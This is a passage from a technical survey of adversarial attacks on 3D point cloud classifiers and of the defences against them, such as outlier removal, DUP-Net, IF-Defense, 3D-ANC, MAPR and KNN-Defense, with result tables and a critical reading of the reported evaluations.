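| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 67.0% | 38.1% | 14.1% |
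| PointNet++ | 38.2% | 25.7% | 11.4% |
| DGCNN | 43.5% | 35.1% | 11.3% |
| PointConv | 35.9% | 30.1% | 11.9% |

PointConv is the fairest test because the fit did not use its scores. Not counting the mistakes PointConv makes without an attack, the geometric attack caused about three quarters as many errors as the saliency attack, which had full access to the network. Removing points at random caused almost no extra errors.

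Naderi and colleagues conclude that which points are critical depends partly on the object itself, on "what makes an airplane - an airplane". On an aeroplane, all three networks relied on points around the tail, wings and tips. But the method itself produces some of this agreement, because the saliency score includes the squared distance from the centre. A point's distance would therefore help to predict its score even if the networks had nothing in common.

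### Whether the original label is still correct

An attack that removes the points that make an object recognisable may destroy the object instead of fooling the network. Zheng and colleagues show a bench that lost its 5% most critical points, about 51 of 1,024, and say that the result can also trick human vision. They say people mistake several of their other attacked clouds for different objects too. They present this as evidence that their score finds the parts that matter, such as the base of a lamp. But it is a problem for an attack, because a network has hardly made a mistake if it doesn't label a cloud as a lamp and people can't see a lamp in it either. However, these remarks rest on a handful of pictures, and they didn't run a study with participants.

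People can recognise objects from very few points if the rest are removed at random. In *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (2025), participants remained highly accurate after random thinning removed 80% of a cloud's 1,024 points, or about 820. By comparison, removing 600 points chosen by saliency brought PointNet's accuracy close to zero in tests by Zheng and colleagues. The experiment with people didn't include deliberately chosen removals, which could mislead them after far fewer points are lost.

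A limit on the number of removed points therefore doesn't guarantee that people won't notice the removal. Ji and colleagues set such a limit to keep the attack imperceptible, but a limit of 100 points allows an attacker to remove the 100 points that make up the handle of a cup as well as 100 points spread over a tabletop. Experience with images isn't a reliable guide to what people will notice either. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019), which introduced GeoA3, argues that people perceive point clouds very differently from images because the clouds have no texture or shading.

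Whether the original label should still be used after points are removed depends on the purpose of the test. For a self-driving car, it should, because mislabeling a pedestrian is dangerous even when the scanner misses half of the body. If the test is meant to evaluate the classifier itself, the original label is fair only if the remaining points contain enough information to identify the object. For example, if a cup without its handle leaves the same points as a small vase, no classifier can label both correctly.

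Transfer tests roughly show how often the information survives. Naderi and colleagues removed 100 points chosen by PointNet's saliency scores. PointNet got 40.0% of the objects wrong, and DGCNN got 17.0% of the same clouds wrong. So for at least 23% of all objects, PointNet failed on a cloud that DGCNN still recognised. Most of PointNet's errors at this budget were therefore failures of the network, not signs of a destroyed object. The same may not be true for 200 points, and two networks trained on the same shapes can both rely on cues that people don't use. A more direct test would be to have people label the attacked clouds and count an attack as successful only if most of them still gave the original label.

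### Missing shape instead of false shape

After an attack that adds or shifts points, a defender can look for points that don't belong to the object and delete them, but an attack that removes points leaves no false points to find. A gap in the surface could reveal the attack on the complete shapes of ModelNet40, but real scans have many gaps even without an attack.

Deleting more points does more damage. When Naderi and colleagues removed 100 points chosen by saliency, PointConv's accuracy fell to 78.0%. Applying statistical outlier removal (SOR) to the attacked clouds lowered it to 69.3%, and simple random sampling (SRS) to 65.1%. On unattacked clouds, these defences reduced accuracy much less, by 1.2 percentage points for SOR and 3.5 for SRS.

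The defender has to supply the missing shape. IF-Defense tries to do this by rebuilding the surface, which raised PointConv's accuracy to 84.4%. To fill in missing parts, a defender must know what whole objects look like, and the remaining points may fit more than one of them. For example, a defender who adds a handle to every plain cylinder will repair the damaged cups but also turn some intact vases into cups.

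## Defences that clean or rebuild the input

These defences leave the classifier unchanged and alter the cloud before the classifier receives it. Some delete points, and others move points or generate new ones. A defender doesn't know which clouds an attacker has changed, so the defence has to process every cloud, which can reduce accuracy on unaltered ones. In most of the tests that follow, the attacker has full access to the classifier but doesn't know about the defence.

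### Simple random sampling

Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes a fixed number of points at random, usually 500, and passes the rest to the classifier. It needs no training and takes about 0.1 milliseconds per cloud.

Suppose an attacker adds 100 points to a cloud of 1,024. Simple random sampling (SRS) keeps 624 of the 1,124 points, so each point has a 55.5% chance of staying, and about 55 of the added points survive on average. SRS therefore can't be expected to remove all the added points, and it helps only if the attack fails when some of them are missing.

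Many attacks on PointNet fail this way, probably for two reasons. An optimised attack often stops just past the boundary between two classes, so a small change can restore the correct label. Also, unlike a point on the object's surface, a stray point that supplies a maximum may have no neighbour to replace it when SRS deletes it, so the pooled feature drops sharply. Attacks that bend the whole shape don't depend on single points, which may be why SRS hardly affected CageAttack and CoSA.

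*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, which introduced random sampling for point clouds, used it to detect attacks rather than to clean the input. The detector classifies many random samples of a cloud and rejects it if the scores vary too much. With samples of 1,000 points, it caught 93.2% of clouds with 32 added points while wrongly rejecting 5% of the unaltered clouds that PointNet had classified correctly. The best detector for clouds with 40 points removed added random noise instead of sampling, and caught only 54.3% at the same false-alarm rate.

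SRS makes a removal attack more damaging because it removes even more points. If the attacker removes 200 points, SRS leaves 324, and DGCNN's accuracy falls steeply below 512. In *IF-Defense*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020) found that SRS lowered DGCNN's accuracy from 91.5% to 81.3% on unaltered clouds, and from 55.1% to 23.8% after a 200-point removal attack.

### Statistical outlier removal

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) chooses which points to delete. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, took the method from robot mapping, where it removes the stray points that 3D scanners produce. For each point, SOR computes dᵢ, the average distance to its k nearest neighbours. This is the quantity that the KNN attack penalises, but without squaring the distances. SOR then takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud and deletes every point with

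dᵢ > μ + α·σ

Zhou and colleagues used k = 2 and α = 1.1. The method assumes that false points are isolated and that real points are evenly spread.

In a simple example, ten points lie on a straight line at positions 0 to 9. An attacker slides the point at 3 along the line to 3.4 and lifts the point at 7 off the line by 3. With k = 2, the average distances are as follows.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.4 (slid) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (lifted) | 8 | 9 |
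| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dᵢ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The mean is 1.47 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so the threshold is about 2.2. SOR deletes the lifted point and keeps the other nine. The slid point has a below-average distance, so SOR doesn't separate it from its neighbours. The attacker never moved the point at 9, but it comes close to deletion because it lost a neighbour when the point at 7 was lifted. Real points on thin parts or at the edge of a hole run the same risk.

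A group of stray points can also pass the test. With k = 2, three stray points placed close together each have two near neighbours, so all three stay, however far they are from the object. With k = 10, the attacker would need a group of eleven.

SOR sets its threshold from the distances within each cloud, so it deletes points from unaltered clouds too. If the distances followed a bell curve, α = 1.1 would remove about 14% of the points, or roughly 140 of 1,024. SOR lowered PointNet's accuracy on unaltered clouds only slightly, from 88.3% to 86.5%.

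To check whether statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes adversarial points, Zhou and colleagues attacked 300 clouds and marked the 4% of points that had moved farthest as adversarial. For most clouds, these points made up a larger share of the points that SOR deleted than of those that simple random sampling (SRS) deleted.

Zhou and colleagues also saw an advantage in SOR's yes-or-no decision about each point. This decision has no useful gradient, so an attacker can't simply include SOR in the usual optimisation. One of their experiments suggests that the missing gradient matters more than the deletion of points. They trained a PointNet with a layer that randomly drops half the points before max pooling but still lets gradients pass through. White-box attacks that shifted or added points reduced its accuracy to 0%. Hiding the gradient doesn't make the classifier itself more stable, and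 attackers can look for ways around it.

### The 2019 claim that point clouds are easy to defend

Based on early results with defences that delete points, Liu, Yu and Su concluded in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* that point cloud classifiers are "more easily defensible compared to 2D image classifiers".

They tested three defences on PointNet. The first was adversarial training on single-step attacks, and the second was outlier removal with k = 10 and α = 1. The third deleted the 100 points whose positions most affected the class scores, as measured by gradients, on the assumption that an attacker would have moved those points. The table gives the share of objects misclassified, among those the undefended PointNet had classified correctly before the attack.

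| Shifting attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outlier removal | Removal of high-gradient points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Ten steps, scaled over the whole cloud | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Ten steps, scaled for each point | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| Ten steps, each point's shift capped | 45.2% | 32.6% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Up to ten points moved far | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% |

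Outlier removal was the best defence against all four attacks. It produced fewer errors on clouds with a few distant strays (0.5%) than on unaltered clouds (2.6%). This may be because distant strays raise σ, which raises the threshold, so SOR deletes fewer real points.

Liu, Yu and Su gave three reasons for their conclusion. Points on a natural object are spread in a predictable way, so a defender can recognise some of the changes. Max pooling hides some points from the attacker, so these stay unchanged and can represent the shape once the altered points are removed. A defender can delete points without destroying the object, whereas deleting pixels leaves visible holes in an image.

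The tests were too narrow to support such a general claim. They covered only shifting attacks, and the attackers did not take the defences into account. Liu, Yu and Su hand-picked 16 ModelNet40 classes whose shapes were easy to tell apart, which made every attack harder. They also did not test an image classifier for comparison.

Later in 2019, Liu and colleagues qualified their own claim that point clouds are easier to defend than images. They designed attacks that used sticks and other connected changes of shape to survive point removal. By 2023, Naderi and Bajić were suggesting that point clouds may instead be harder to defend, because the changes are more difficult to identify and remove and people are less familiar with this kind of data.

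### DUP-Net

DUP-Net follows SOR with PU-Net, a network that adds points, and the classifier then labels the denser cloud. PU-Net learns from small patches of 3D models how points lie on a surface, and turns a sparse patch into a denser one. Its training rewards output points that lie close to the true surface and penalises points that crowd together. Zhou and colleagues trained one version on only 60 models, and it returned four times as many points as it received.

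The method assumes that SOR has removed the false points and that the remaining points still cover the object well enough to show where its surface lies. The table shows PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 with the whole defence and with its parts.

| Attack | No defence | SRS | SOR | Upsampling alone | DUP-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 86.3% |
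| Shifting | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% | 23.9% | 84.5% |
| Adding, Hausdorff | 12.7% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 62.7% |
| Adding, Chamfer | 11.8% | 59.5% | 59.1% | 18.0% | 61.4% |
| Adding three clusters | 0.7% | 92.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 87.6% |
| Adding three objects | 2.7% | 92.4% | Not tested | Not tested | 68.4% |
| Removing 50 points | 75.5% | 68.1% | 71.3% | 76.1% | 73.9% |
| Removing 100 points | 63.2% | 56.4% | 60.0% | 67.7% | 64.3% |
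| Removing 200 points | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 48.1% | 43.7% |

Against attacks that shift points, statistical outlier removal (SOR) provides nearly all the protection, and upsampling adds only about 3 percentage points. Upsampling alone is a weak defence because the network also adds new points around stray ones.

Against removal, the SOR step in DUP-Net makes the upsampling step less effective. After 200 points were removed, upsampling alone raised accuracy from 39.1% to 48.1%, but SOR followed by upsampling raised it only to 43.7%. Zhou and colleagues explain that SOR further damages the remaining shape. Points at the edge of a new hole have lost some of their neighbours, so SOR is more likely to delete them and widen the hole. With 50 points removed, DUP-Net did slightly worse than no defence. The paper's summary gives an improvement of 9.0 percentage points under removal for its best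 defence, which is the figure for upsampling alone.

SRS did better than DUP-Net against clusters and miniature objects. Many of a cluster's points may pass SOR's test because they are close together, and the upsampling network can then make the cluster denser. Both SRS results are also higher than PointNet's accuracy on unaltered clouds. Zhou and colleagues don't explain this, but the original attacks on PointNet used only the ten largest classes, so these rows may come from objects that are easier to classify.

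The figures for attacks that add points are uncertain. Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of attack against SOR with the same k and α, and PointNet's accuracy was 82% to 83%, compared with about 60% here. The two teams implemented the attacks separately, and the details of the implementation apparently affect how well SOR works.

How well DUP-Net works also depends on the classifier behind it. Zhou and colleagues tested DGCNN on clouds whose points had been shifted to fool PointNet. DGCNN classified 91.2% of them correctly without a defence but only 40.7% with DUP-Net. For clouds with 200 points removed, DUP-Net lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 26.7%. They concluded that their defence suits only white-box attacks and that a defender facing transferred clouds doesn't need it. But a defender can't tell in advance which network an attacker used to compute a cloud.

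In tests by Wu and colleagues, DUP-Net lowered DGCNN's accuracy from 91.5% to 53.5% even on unaltered clouds. They attribute this to the higher density of the clouds DUP-Net produces. The 20 neighbours that DGCNN uses for each point make up about 2% of a cloud of 1,024 points but only 0.5% of a cloud of 4,096, so each neighbourhood covers about a quarter of the surface it covered during training. Training DGCNN on the denser clouds might solve this.

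### IF-Defense

DUP-Net adds points only near those that remain, so it can't restore an aeroplane's missing nose. IF-Defense might be able to, because it uses a network trained on whole objects. "IF" stands for implicit function, which describes a shape by giving the probability that each position in space lies inside it. The surface is the boundary between inside and outside.

The defence has four steps:

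1. SOR deletes isolated points.
2. An encoder turns the remaining points into a shape code z.
3. From z, the implicit function f(z, x) computes the probability that a position x lies inside the object. The defence places the surface where this probability equals τ = 0.2.
4. The defence copies or drops points until the cloud has its usual number, then moves them in 200 small steps towards the surface while spreading them out.

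In the last step, it minimises

Σᵢ CE(f(z, xᵢ), τ) + λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/h²)

where j runs over the five nearest neighbours of point i. CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when f equals τ, so the first sum pulls points onto the surface. The second sum penalises crowding. With h = 0.03, the contribution of a pair of points is lowest when they are about 0.021 apart, so points closer than this push each other away. This evens out changes along the surface, which SOR can't detect. Wu and colleagues set λ to 500. Much smaller values left parts of the object thinly covered, and much larger ones pulled points off the surface.

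The encoder and the implicit function were trained on complete, clean shapes, first from ShapeNet and then from ModelNet40. If an aeroplane is missing its nose, the encoder can therefore still produce a code for an aeroplane with one. The predicted surface then extends into the gap, and the points can spread onto it.

The predicted surface can also lose parts of the object. Wu and colleagues tested a simpler version that builds a mesh from the predicted surface and samples a new cloud from it. In one example, the mesh of a chair had no legs, and PointNet labelled the new cloud a monitor. The full method kept the legs. Where the implicit function f predicts no surface, it is almost constant, so its gradient is close to zero and the points there stay where they are.

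Stray points far from the object should stay in place for the same reason, so SOR is essential as the first step. Without it, DGCNN's accuracy against added points fell from 84.2% to 48.6%. Against attacks that remove points, leaving out SOR raised accuracy from 73.2% to 74.4%.

The next table shows the accuracy that Wu and colleagues measured on ModelNet40. The LG-GAN attack uses a trained network to generate the whole altered cloud for a chosen target label.

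| Attack | PointNet, no defence | PointNet, DUP-Net | PointNet, IF-Defense | DGCNN, no defence | DGCNN, DUP-Net | DGCNN, IF-Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.4% | 87.8% | 87.6% | 91.5% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Shifting | 0.0% | 84.6% | 86.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% | 85.5% |
| KNN | 8.5% | 80.3% | 87.0% | 20.0% | 35.5% | 82.3% |
| AdvPC | 0.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% | 9.2% | 29.4% | 79.1% |
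| LG-GAN | 4.4% | 35.8% | 48.1% | 15.4% | 21.4% | 50.7% |
| Adding, Chamfer | 0.0% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 44.9% | 84.2% |
| Removing 200 points | 40.2% | 46.9% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 36.0% | 73.2% |

On PointNet, IF-Defense improves only slightly on DUP-Net against simple attacks that shift or add points, where statistical outlier removal (SOR) already removes most of the false points. Its largest gain is against attacks that remove points, although accuracy remains 23 percentage points lower than on unaltered clouds. It also helps when an attack computed on one model is used against another. With AdvPC attacks computed on PointNet, it raised DGCNN's accuracy from 74.5% to 85.6%.

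Part of IF-Defense's advantage over DUP-Net may come from extra training. IF-Defense initially lowered accuracy on unaltered clouds by up to 5 percentage points, so Wu and colleagues retrained the classifiers on a mixture of original and restored clouds. They describe this step only for IF-Defense. If they tested DUP-Net with the original classifiers, the comparison favours IF-Defense, especially on DGCNN.

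IF-Defense works far better when points are removed at random than when an attacker chooses which to remove. When Wu and colleagues deleted 800 of 1,024 points at random, DGCNN's accuracy was 16.6% without a defence and 81.1% with IF-Defense. When an attacker chose the points, removing only 200 reduced accuracy to 73.2% even with the defence. The points left after random deletion still outline the whole object, and the encoder depends more on that outline than on a dense cloud.

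All these tests used clean, computer-designed shapes. Wu and colleagues also trained an implicit function on ShapeNet alone and used it on ModelNet40, which lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. But ShapeNet's shapes are also computer-designed, so this result is weak evidence about real scans, which have missing sides and include pieces of wall or furniture. The encoder would have to represent these pieces as part of the object, and the implicit function might complete a half-scanned chair into something else. SOR might also delete real points where the scan has few points. A test on ScanObjectNN would show how serious these risks are.

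Speed is another limit. On the same graphics card, SOR took 0.002 seconds per cloud, DUP-Net took 0.38 seconds and the faster full version of IF-Defense took 1.0 second. IF-Defense is slow because it repeats the optimisation for every cloud. Later defences also rebuild the input, but with diffusion models instead of implicit functions.

### Turning the cloud into an image

*Robust 3D Point Clouds Classification based on Declarative Defenders* (2024) doesn't try to recover a clean cloud. It maps the points onto a fixed grid of pixels and passes the resulting picture to an ordinary image classifier. "Declarative" means that the mapping is defined as the solution of an optimisation problem, not as a chain of network layers. The paper tests three mappings:

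- Projection drops the z coordinate and rounds x and y down to the nearest pixel of a 456 × 456 image.
- Graph drawing divides the cloud into 32 clusters, gives each cluster a cell of a 16 × 16 grid, and arranges its points on a smaller grid inside that cell. It writes the points' 3D coordinates into the pixels as colour values.
- Rendering makes a depth map, in which nearer points are brighter, and uses a network to turn it into a realistic picture of the object.

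The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 before and after FGSM, the single-step attack that shifts points. The lattice classifier is an earlier design that projects points onto a triangular grid.

| Classifier | No attack | FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 90.2% | 46.0% |
| Lattice | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Projection | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Graph drawing | 85.0% | 24.8% |
| Rendering | 88.3% | 88.3% |

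Three of the four image-based classifiers lost no accuracy, more likely because the attack never changed the clouds than because the classifiers were robust to it. Rounding produces the same pixel for a range of positions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and FGSM doesn't move a coordinate whose gradient is zero.

Graph drawing failed because the colour values carry the coordinates directly to the image classifier, which gives the attacker a usable gradient. The paper confirms this with a further experiment in which the projection classifier also received the 3D coordinates as colour values, and the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time.

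Rounding could still absorb very small shifts. If an object of width 2 fills the image, each pixel is about 0.0044 wide, and a point that stays within its pixel doesn't change the picture. A shift that only changes z has no effect on the projection. But FGSM used a step of 0.1 here, enough to move a point by about 23 pixels along each axis if the attacker knew which way to move it. An attacker could find that direction with a transfer attack, by computing the shift on PointNet. The paper reports no test of such an attack, or of attacks that add or remove points.

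## Defences that change the classifier

A defender can also change the classifier, by training it differently or by changing how it turns features into a label. If this makes it less sensitive to an attack, the defender no longer has to find the altered points.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows the classifier attacked clouds together with their correct labels. In its standard form, it solves one optimisation problem inside another:

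min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over x' of J(θ, x', y)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training cloud with the correct label y, x' is any cloud the budget allows, and J is the classification loss. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the x' that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low even on these worst clouds.

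Adversarial training ideally uses the allowed change to each point cloud that most increases the classifier's loss. Nobody can find that change exactly for a deep network, so defenders usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The network then learns to resist the clouds that PGD finds, which aren't necessarily the worst ones. Training on a weak attack gives weak protection, which may be why PointNet still made many errors under ten-step attacks after Liu, Yu and Su trained it on single-step ones.

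Attacking every training example is slow. In *Beyond Defenses*, Alonso, Li and Li (2026) ran 20 PGD steps on each batch of clouds, and every step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. Their timings imply that this training took roughly four to five times as long as ordinary training. They weighted the original and attacked clouds equally and limited the L₂ length of each shift to 0.05. If that limit covers the whole cloud of 2,048 points, which the paper doesn't specify, an even shift would move each point by only about 0.001.

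The table averages their accuracy figures over five networks: PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, and the newer CurveNet and PointMLP. They appear to have attacked each trained network directly.

| Attack | ModelNet40, ordinary training | ModelNet40, adversarial training | ScanObjectNN, ordinary training | ScanObjectNN, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.5% | 90.9% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
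| Shifting, PGD with an L₂ limit | 74.8% | 86.3% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Shifting, PGD with a limit per coordinate | 21.0% | 38.4% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Adding 100 points | 12.1% | 19.3% | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| Removing 100 points | 88.9% | 89.9% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The training worked well against the kind of shift it used, but the networks still misclassified most objects under PGD with a limit per coordinate. Against added points, the training helped a little on clean shapes and hurt slightly on real scans. The removal test gives little evidence of whether the training helps, because it deleted fewer than 5% of the points and the ordinary networks lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy.

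Given how max pooling works, training a classifier on clouds with small shifts may not protect it against added or removed points. This training can make a point's features change less near the object's surface, but it doesn't constrain the features at positions far from the surface, because the training clouds have no points there. An added point can therefore still produce a very high value, which max pooling would select. Shifted clouds also keep all their points, so the network isn't trained on clouds with missing parts.

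Training a classifier on shifted clouds can even make it more vulnerable to added or removed points. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, fine-tuned PointNet on IFGM examples, which raised its accuracy under IFGM from 1.6% to 15.1%. But its accuracy fell from 48.7% to 22.0% under an adding attack, and from 65.0% to 36.3% when the attacker removed 200 of 2,048 points. This may not be a fair test of the method, because the same fine-tuning lowered PCT's accuracy even under IFGM, which suggests that the training itself went badly. Hybrid training, which mixes examples from several kinds of attack, is an obvious remedy for such narrow training.

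### Evenly separated classes

Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of existing classifiers to overlapping features. If the features of bottles and vases lie close together, a small change to a bottle's point cloud can make the classifier label it a vase. Their defence, 3D-ANC, separates the features of different classes without using attacked clouds in training.

The last layer of a classifier usually has one weight vector wₖ for each class k. For an object with feature vector h, it picks the class with the largest dot product wₖ · h. During long training on balanced data, the features of each class tend to gather around their average and the averages to spread out evenly, a pattern researchers call neural collapse. With K classes, the angle between any two class directions then has a cosine of −1/(K−1). Three classes are 120 degrees apart, and four point to the corners of a regular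 tetrahedron.

3D-ANC imposes this arrangement from the start and trains the rest of the network to fit it:

1. It replaces the last layer with K evenly separated directions. For an object of class k, the training minimises (wₖ · h − c)²/(2c), where c is the largest value the product can reach. The loss is lowest when h points along wₖ at full length.
2. The whole set of directions can rotate during training, but the angles between them stay the same. Huang and colleagues added this because ModelNet40 is unbalanced, with about 900 chairs and fewer than a tenth as many bowls.
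3. After ten rounds of training, a second loss pulls h towards the average feature vector of its own class and pushes it away from that of the nearest other class. This targets pairs with similar shapes, such as desks and tables.

With 40 classes, the angle between two class directions is only 91.5 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, so the wide angles probably matter less than pulling each class tightly onto one direction.

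The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 with and without 3D-ANC, under attacks that add, shift or remove points. The adding attack inserted 256 points, and the removing attack deleted 200 of 2,048.

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet, 3D-ANC | DGCNN | DGCNN, 3D-ANC | PCT | PCT, 3D-ANC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% | 90.9% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Shifting, IFGM | 1.6% | 80.2% | 0.0% | 84.3% | 7.4% | 75.2% |
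| Shifting, AdvPC | 17.6% | 77.9% | 4.3% | 81.3% | 26.2% | 75.5% |
| Shifting, GeoA3 | 8.1% | 55.3% | 4.8% | 31.9% | 9.8% | 50.0% |
| Shifting, SI | 18.7% | 53.0% | 2.5% | 28.4% | 3.6% | 24.6% |
| Adding | 48.7% | 75.6% | 27.4% | 69.9% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Removing | 65.0% | 80.4% | 69.6% | 84.6% | 82.9% | 82.2% |

The 3D-ANC paper's main result is a rise in DGCNN's accuracy under attack from 27.2% to 80.9%, averaged over five attacks. The average leaves out GeoA3 and SI, against which the defended DGCNN still failed on about 70% of objects. PointCutMix, an older method that trains on mixtures of two objects, did better than 3D-ANC against these two attacks on both DGCNN and PCT.

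The paper doesn't say whether the attackers computed their clouds on the defended network, but one result suggests that they did, at least for adversarial training. PointNet's accuracy under AdvPC was 17.6% with ordinary training and 4.9% with adversarial training. If the clouds had been made for the ordinary network, they should have fooled it more often than the retrained one. If the attackers treated 3D-ANC the same way, its results are more impressive than they would be in a transfer test. But 3D-ANC also runs SOR before classification, and SOR has no useful gradient. An attacker who ignored that step would not have accounted for everything the attack had to overcome.

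### A correlation of 0.96

To support their explanation, Huang and colleagues compared how well separated the classes were with how well each version of PointNet withstood attacks. They measured separation with the silhouette coefficient. For one object, it is

s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

where a is the average distance from the object's features to those of its own class, and b is the average distance to those of the nearest other class. With a = 1 and b = 4, s is 0.75. The average of s over all objects correlated at 0.96 with the average accuracy under five attacks.

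The correlation is based on only nine versions of one network, tested on one dataset. Four of the nine are 3D-ANC itself or reduced forms of it, and their average accuracy under attack was between 71% and 79%. The other five, the ordinary PointNet and four earlier defences, averaged between 25% and 45%. When two groups are this far apart, almost any measure that distinguishes them will correlate strongly with accuracy. Replacing the silhouette coefficient with a yes or no for whether a version has the evenly separated directions still gives a correlation of 0.95.

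The data therefore fit the idea that separating the classes causes robustness, but they also fit other explanations. The new last layer and its loss could make PointNet harder to attack in some other way and separate the classes as a side effect. If all four versions ran SOR first, they also shared its advantage. A stronger test would vary the separation within one method, or compare many defences that weren't designed to increase it.

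Tests of 3D-ANC with parts removed show that the evenly separated directions matter most. On PointNet, they alone raised average accuracy under attack from 39.5% to 77.6%, and the complete method reached 78.8%. Adding the rotation but not the second loss lowered the average to 74.0%.

### Predictions that follow the geometry

Alonso and colleagues propose manifold-aligned point recognition (MAPR), a defence based on the idea that a network's prediction should change little when the object's geometry changes little. The "manifold" is the object's surface.

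MAPR first gives each point 17 extra numbers, computed from its 20 nearest neighbours. One is the distance between the point and the weighted average of its neighbours, which is small on a flat, evenly sampled surface and larger at an edge. Another twelve are the point's three coordinates after one, two, four and eight rounds of averaging with the neighbours. The last four are meant to describe the density of points, but they carry no information as the paper defines them. Each is a weighted average of ones, with weights that add up to 1, so it always equals 1.

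During training, the network classifies each cloud X along with a copy X' that has been slightly rotated and has random noise on its coordinates. The training minimises

J + λ · D(p, q)/(‖Φ(X) − Φ(X')‖² + ε)

Here p and q are the class probabilities that the network predicts for the two clouds, and D measures how much they differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over both directions. Φ is the extra numbers, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the geometry changes half as much, the penalty for the same change in prediction is about four times as large.

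Training with MAPR needs no attacked clouds, but it takes 2 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. Alonso and colleagues tested it against six shifting attacks, one adding attack and one removing attack. Under PGD with a per-coordinate limit, MAPR raised average accuracy across the five networks on ModelNet40 from 21.0% to 54.0%, compared with 38.4% for adversarial training. On real scans, accuracy under the same attack reached only 12.4%. When points were removed, MAPR did slightly worse than ordinary training on ModelNet40, at 88.6% compared with 88.9%.

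The results of attacks that add points vary so much between networks that an average would hide the differences. The table shows each network's accuracy after an attacker added 100 points.

| Network | ModelNet40, ordinary training | ModelNet40, MAPR | ScanObjectNN, ordinary training | ScanObjectNN, MAPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 11.6% | 36.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| PointNet++ | 16.5% | 56.1% | 13.2% | 33.5% |
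| DGCNN | 25.7% | 43.6% | 32.1% | 7.5% |
| CurveNet | 0.4% | 42.3% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| PointMLP | 6.3% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 61.4% |

Alonso and colleagues suggest that small rotations and noise don't prepare a network for added points, because these points create local patterns that don't belong to the object's surface. They recommend running SOR first, which raised MAPR's accuracy under adding on every network. For PointNet on ModelNet40, however, accuracy with SOR was higher with ordinary training (81.3%) than with MAPR (70.1%).

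The two parts of MAPR achieve little separately against some attacks. Under PGD with a limit per coordinate, PointNet++ reached 8.6% with only the extra numbers, 11.5% with only the penalty and 61.8% with both. The two parts may reinforce each other, but the extra numbers depend on the coordinates, and the paper doesn't say whether the attack's gradients accounted for this. If they didn't, the attack missed part of the effect of moving a point, and a network that had learned to rely on the averaged coordinates would look more robust than it is.

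### Labels from similar training objects

KNN-Defense, which has no connection to the KNN attack, leaves the network's weights alone and changes only how it chooses a label. Jamali, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues (2025), in *KNN-Defense*, start from the assumption that an attack pushes a cloud away from the region where natural clouds lie. They replace its prediction with those of nearby natural clouds:

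1. The network computes the features of the input, usually after pooling.
2. The defence finds the k training objects with the most similar features, where k is between 5 and 15 depending on the network.
3. It averages the class probabilities that the network gives for these training objects and picks the class with the highest average.

Suppose an attack has pushed a bottle across the boundary to "vase", but its five nearest neighbours are four bottles and one vase. If the network is confident about each neighbour, averaging its predictions for them gives about 80% for "bottle". This averaging should work well against attacks that stop just past the boundary, but less well against attacks that move the features deep into the wrong class, where most of the neighbours also belong to that class.

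The neighbours can be weighted equally or by how confident the network is about each. The choice made little difference, at most about 1.3 percentage points on ModelNet40.

The paper's summary reports gains against point removal of 20.1 percentage points on PointNet, 3.6 on PointNet++, 3.44 on DGCNN and 7.74 on PCT, but doesn't name the baseline. The figures match the margin over IF-Defense, the best rival defence, after an attacker removed 200 points.

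| Network | No defence | IF-Defense | KNN-Defense | Gain over IF-Defense | Gain over no defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 27.11% | 54.54% | 74.64% | 20.10 | 47.53 |
| PointNet++ | 62.72% | 68.52% | 72.12% | 3.60 | 9.40 |
| DGCNN | 63.01% | 73.99% | 77.43% | 3.44 | 14.42 |
| PCT | 66.00% | 75.49% | 83.23% | 7.74 | 17.23 |

The large gain on PointNet depends partly on how well IF-Defense performed in the comparison. IF-Defense scored ten percentage points higher in the earlier test by Wu and colleagues, although that test used a retrained PointNet.

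KNN-Defense has an advantage against attacks that remove points because it doesn't have to rebuild the missing part. A cup without its handle may still have features closer to those of complete cups than to those of other objects. However, the defence lowered PointNet's accuracy on unattacked clouds from 88.1% to 83.6%.

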